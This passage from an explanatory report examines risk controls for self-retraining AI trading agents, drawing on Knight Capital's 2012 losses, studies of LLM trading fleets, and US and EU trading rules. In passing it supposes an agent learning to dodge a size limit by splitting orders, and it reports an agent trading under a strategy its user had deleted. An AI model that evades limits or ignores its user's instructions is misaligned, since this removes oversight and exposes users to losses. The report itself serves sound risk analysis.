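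The daily loss limit blocks purchases but not sales, so that the fallback policy can still sell. The kill switch cancels orders but leaves the account holding whatever it has already bought.

Limits can also block good orders. If the account grows to $250,000, a 5% purchase costs $12,500 and exceeds the size limit. A self-retraining agent might then learn to get around the limit by splitting the purchase in two. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, calls for "hard blocks" that traders cannot override or avoid by splitting an order. It also recommends "soft blocks", which warn the trader at a lower threshold and can be overridden. An agent is in the same position as the trader, so its hard blocks belong in the invariant core.

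Many trading systems split large orders into smaller ones to get better prices. ESMA therefore expects firms to check each small order and also compare the running total with the original order, in case the splitting program gets stuck in a loop, as happened at Knight Capital in 2012.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker whose orders made up about 10% of trading in US shares, lost over $460 million because of one incomplete software installation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in the order that settled its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

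Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. Orders for the programme carried a flag that told the router to use the new code. Years earlier, the same flag had switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

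Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted filled shares to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on again.

1. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and no second person checked the work.
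2. At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but the e-mails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.
3. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg.
4. Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven correct servers. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so more orders activated it.
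5. By the time Knight stopped the router, about 45 minutes after the trouble began, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought a net $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short a net $3.15 billion of others.

The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a size limit on individual orders would have let nearly all of them through. Knight did not compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it, a check that would have exposed the fault. Its price limit, set 9.5% away from the market, did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening.

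Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unexplained positions collected, but no code connected that limit to the sending of orders. If the positions grew at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy.

Ten months earlier, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system but did not check whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

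### What out-of-sample testing could not have caught

Knight's router carried out customers' orders and had no trading policy of its own. Even if its new code had been a candidate policy, a backtest on ten years of unseen data would have missed the fault, because it would have run the correct file on a test computer, and the fault was that one server lacked the file.

Shadow trading would have missed the fault as well, because it sends no orders. The staged installation didn't reveal it either, because the exchange's programme had not begun and there were no flagged orders to process. Sending a flagged order for one share through each server, with a person watching, could have revealed it at very little cost. The SEC also concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the losses.

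Code can do that double-check by calculating a fingerprint of the file on every machine, which is a short string that changes if the file does. The code then blocks trading unless every fingerprint matches that of the approved version. This check matters more for an agent that retrains itself because it installs new files so often. An agent that installs a new policy on eight machines every trading night makes about 2,000 installations a year. If one in 10,000 fails silently, there is about an 18% chance that at least one machine will trade on the wrong policy during the year.

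Knight's attempted repair shows why operators need to test rollbacks too. The old code had been harmless while no order carried the flag, but when Knight restored it on 1 August, it received orders it had never been meant to handle. Disconnecting the router first would have stopped the losses from growing while staff looked for the cause, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

### Two fleets of LLM trading agents

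The six-month record that Barton and colleagues published in September 2026 covers two fleets of agents, and only one traded mainly with real money.

| | Real-money fleet | Mostly simulated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 February to 18 March 2026 | 8 June to 15 August 2026 |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599, with 91 to 117 active at once |
| Activity | About 300,000 blockchain transactions | 14,596 trades |
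| Money | Customers' cryptocurrency | Mostly $10,000 paper accounts |
| In profit | 16.2% of accounts over the whole run | 15% of agents active in the last week |

The mostly simulated fleet also had a small real-money section with 5,035 trades. The published description leaves it unclear whether the 14,596 include them.

In the real-money fleet, the median account lost about half its value. Customers as a group withdrew 92% as much cryptocurrency as they had deposited, so large accounts probably did better than small ones. Barton and colleagues do not break down the losses by cause, but the 2.3% fee must have contributed. Buying and then selling a token cost about 4.5%, and fees on roughly $20 million of trading would total about $460,000.

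The evidence on causes is better for the other fleet, whose agents traded with borrowed money. When such a position loses too much, the exchange closes it by force, which is called liquidation. Only 3.2% of 6,400 closed positions were liquidated, but they accounted for 74% of the total loss on losing positions. The agents borrowed as heavily in volatile markets as in calm ones, with a median position five times the money behind it. The median loss per position rose from 0.11% in the calmest sixth of cases to 0.98% in the most volatile sixth.

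Asking the agents to work out the risk did not help. In 45% of purchases and short sales, the agent stated how far the price could move before liquidation, but these positions were the same size as the others. They were also liquidated more often, 5.8% of the time compared with 1.2%. Barton and colleagues think agents planning aggressive trades were more likely to make the statement.

In a replay of the recorded positions, a coded rule that automatically closed each one after a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the result by an average of 0.39% per position. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding disastrous losses. The fleet would still have lost money under every exit rule that Barton and colleagues tried.

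Operational faults also left some accounts unprotected. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions had no automatic exit because the system had reached a quota and did not retry. Sending the purchase and its exit as a single request, which the exchange accepts or rejects as a whole, would prevent this. Another agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing the strategy three weeks later. In one comparison of models, 14.9% of the agents' requests failed even though the connection reported success, much like AllPath's option orders without order numbers.

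Neither fleet tests the architecture for self-retraining agents. Users chose the settings and wrote the strategies, and Barton and colleagues do not report any agent rewriting its own strategy, code or model. Agents in the mostly simulated fleet kept notes, which is a mild form of self-revision if the agents read their notes before trading. Agents that wrote notes more often tended to earn less (correlation −0.2), but losing money may have led them to write more.

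Finder reports that on 22 February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small cryptocurrency tip and instead sent everything it held, which the bot valued at about $250,000. A cap on each transfer would have limited the loss, but a backtest of the bot's trading policy would not have covered tips.

### What US law requires

The main US rule on order limits is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that let customers use this access, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). They need controls that are reasonably designed to block:

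- orders that exceed a credit or capital limit set in advance, for each customer and for the whole firm;
- orders with an erroneous price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period;
- duplicate orders.

The firm must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate procedures for deploying code and responding to incidents, so the rule also covers how a broker installs software.

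The market access rule puts no duties on the broker's customer or the agent's developer, and it does not require anyone to test whether the agent's trading policy is any good. A customer with $100,000 could spend it on shares and lose all of it without exceeding the broker's credit limit.

The market access rule may change slightly. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the Order Protection Rule, which protects investors from trades at worse prices than those displayed elsewhere, with comments due by 17 August, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026). The market access rule refers to that rule and would need a matching amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026). Its order limits would apparently stay.

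It is unsettled whether brokers owe anything more to customers who use agents. Members of Congress Foster and Sherman (2026) wrote to the SEC on 23 June 2026 to ask whether it had required or recommended order-size and position limits for agents, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties. No public reply had been reported when Finder reviewed the issue. FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, warned in its 2026 report that an agent with a badly designed reward could learn to make decisions that harm the investor. It expects firms to supervise such tools under its existing rules, which apply to any technology.

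### What EU law requires

EU law covers testing as well as order limits. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016*, 2016) applies to investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading.

- Testing comes before any deployment or substantial update, in an environment separate from live trading. The firm has to ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the release.
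- Controlled deployment means setting limits beforehand on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of trading venues.
- Order checks cover price, value, volume and the number of messages. The firm must also count how often a strategy has run and disable it after a set number of repetitions until a member of staff turns it back on. A limit like this on Power Peg could have stopped it early.
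- Kill functionality lets the firm cancel any or all of its unfilled orders at once. The firm must also know which algorithm sent each order.
- Material changes need a review beforehand by a designated person. The firm must record when each change was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it.

A private investor with a trading agent is not an investment firm and has none of these duties. A firm that lets clients send orders straight to an exchange under the firm's trading code must apply its own checks to those orders. ESMA holds the firm solely responsible for any client that isn't itself a regulated firm. Customers of retail apps usually don't have this access.

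Algorithmic trading rules apply even when a person approves each order, because ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a computer chose the price, quantity or timing. The EU's AI Act adds little at present because its list of high-risk uses does not include algorithmic trading, although the list is reviewed every year.

### Is every self-update a material change?

In a non-binding briefing from February 2026, ESMA expects regulated EU firms to test an algorithm again after each material change. It defines a material change as any modification that "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of the algorithm. When a firm is expected to retest a self-retraining agent therefore depends on which updates meet this definition.

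Taken literally, the definition covers nearly every promotion, since a new policy is meant to behave differently. Even a small prompt edit can qualify. Barton and colleagues found that moving one sentence about fees changed what their agents mentioned in most reasoning records.

Other parts of the briefing support a narrower reading. ESMA calls it "good practice", not a requirement, to consider a new test after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change, which implies that a single one may not be material. For example, an agent that loosens its stop by 0.2 percentage points every night moves it from 5% to 8% in 15 nights, which makes the planned loss on each trade 60% larger. The firm therefore needs a fixed reference like the one in Lonkar's gate, and the last fully tested version can serve as one.

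If every promotion is material, an agent that changes its policy each trading night needs about 250 tests and 250 authorisations a year. The kind of automatic approval AllPath used for five weeks would not meet the requirement that a designated person authorise each substantial update.

A firm might argue that it has authorised the retraining method once and that each night's policy is simply the method's output. The regulation does not address this. The argument is fairly convincing for an agent that can only move a stop between 5% and 8%, if the firm has tested that whole range. It is much weaker for an agent that writes new code, because nobody can test in advance everything it might write.

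Even retesting after every update would not be a gate, because the regulation requires an algorithm to behave as intended and maintain orderly trading. A candidate can meet both conditions and still earn less than the incumbent.
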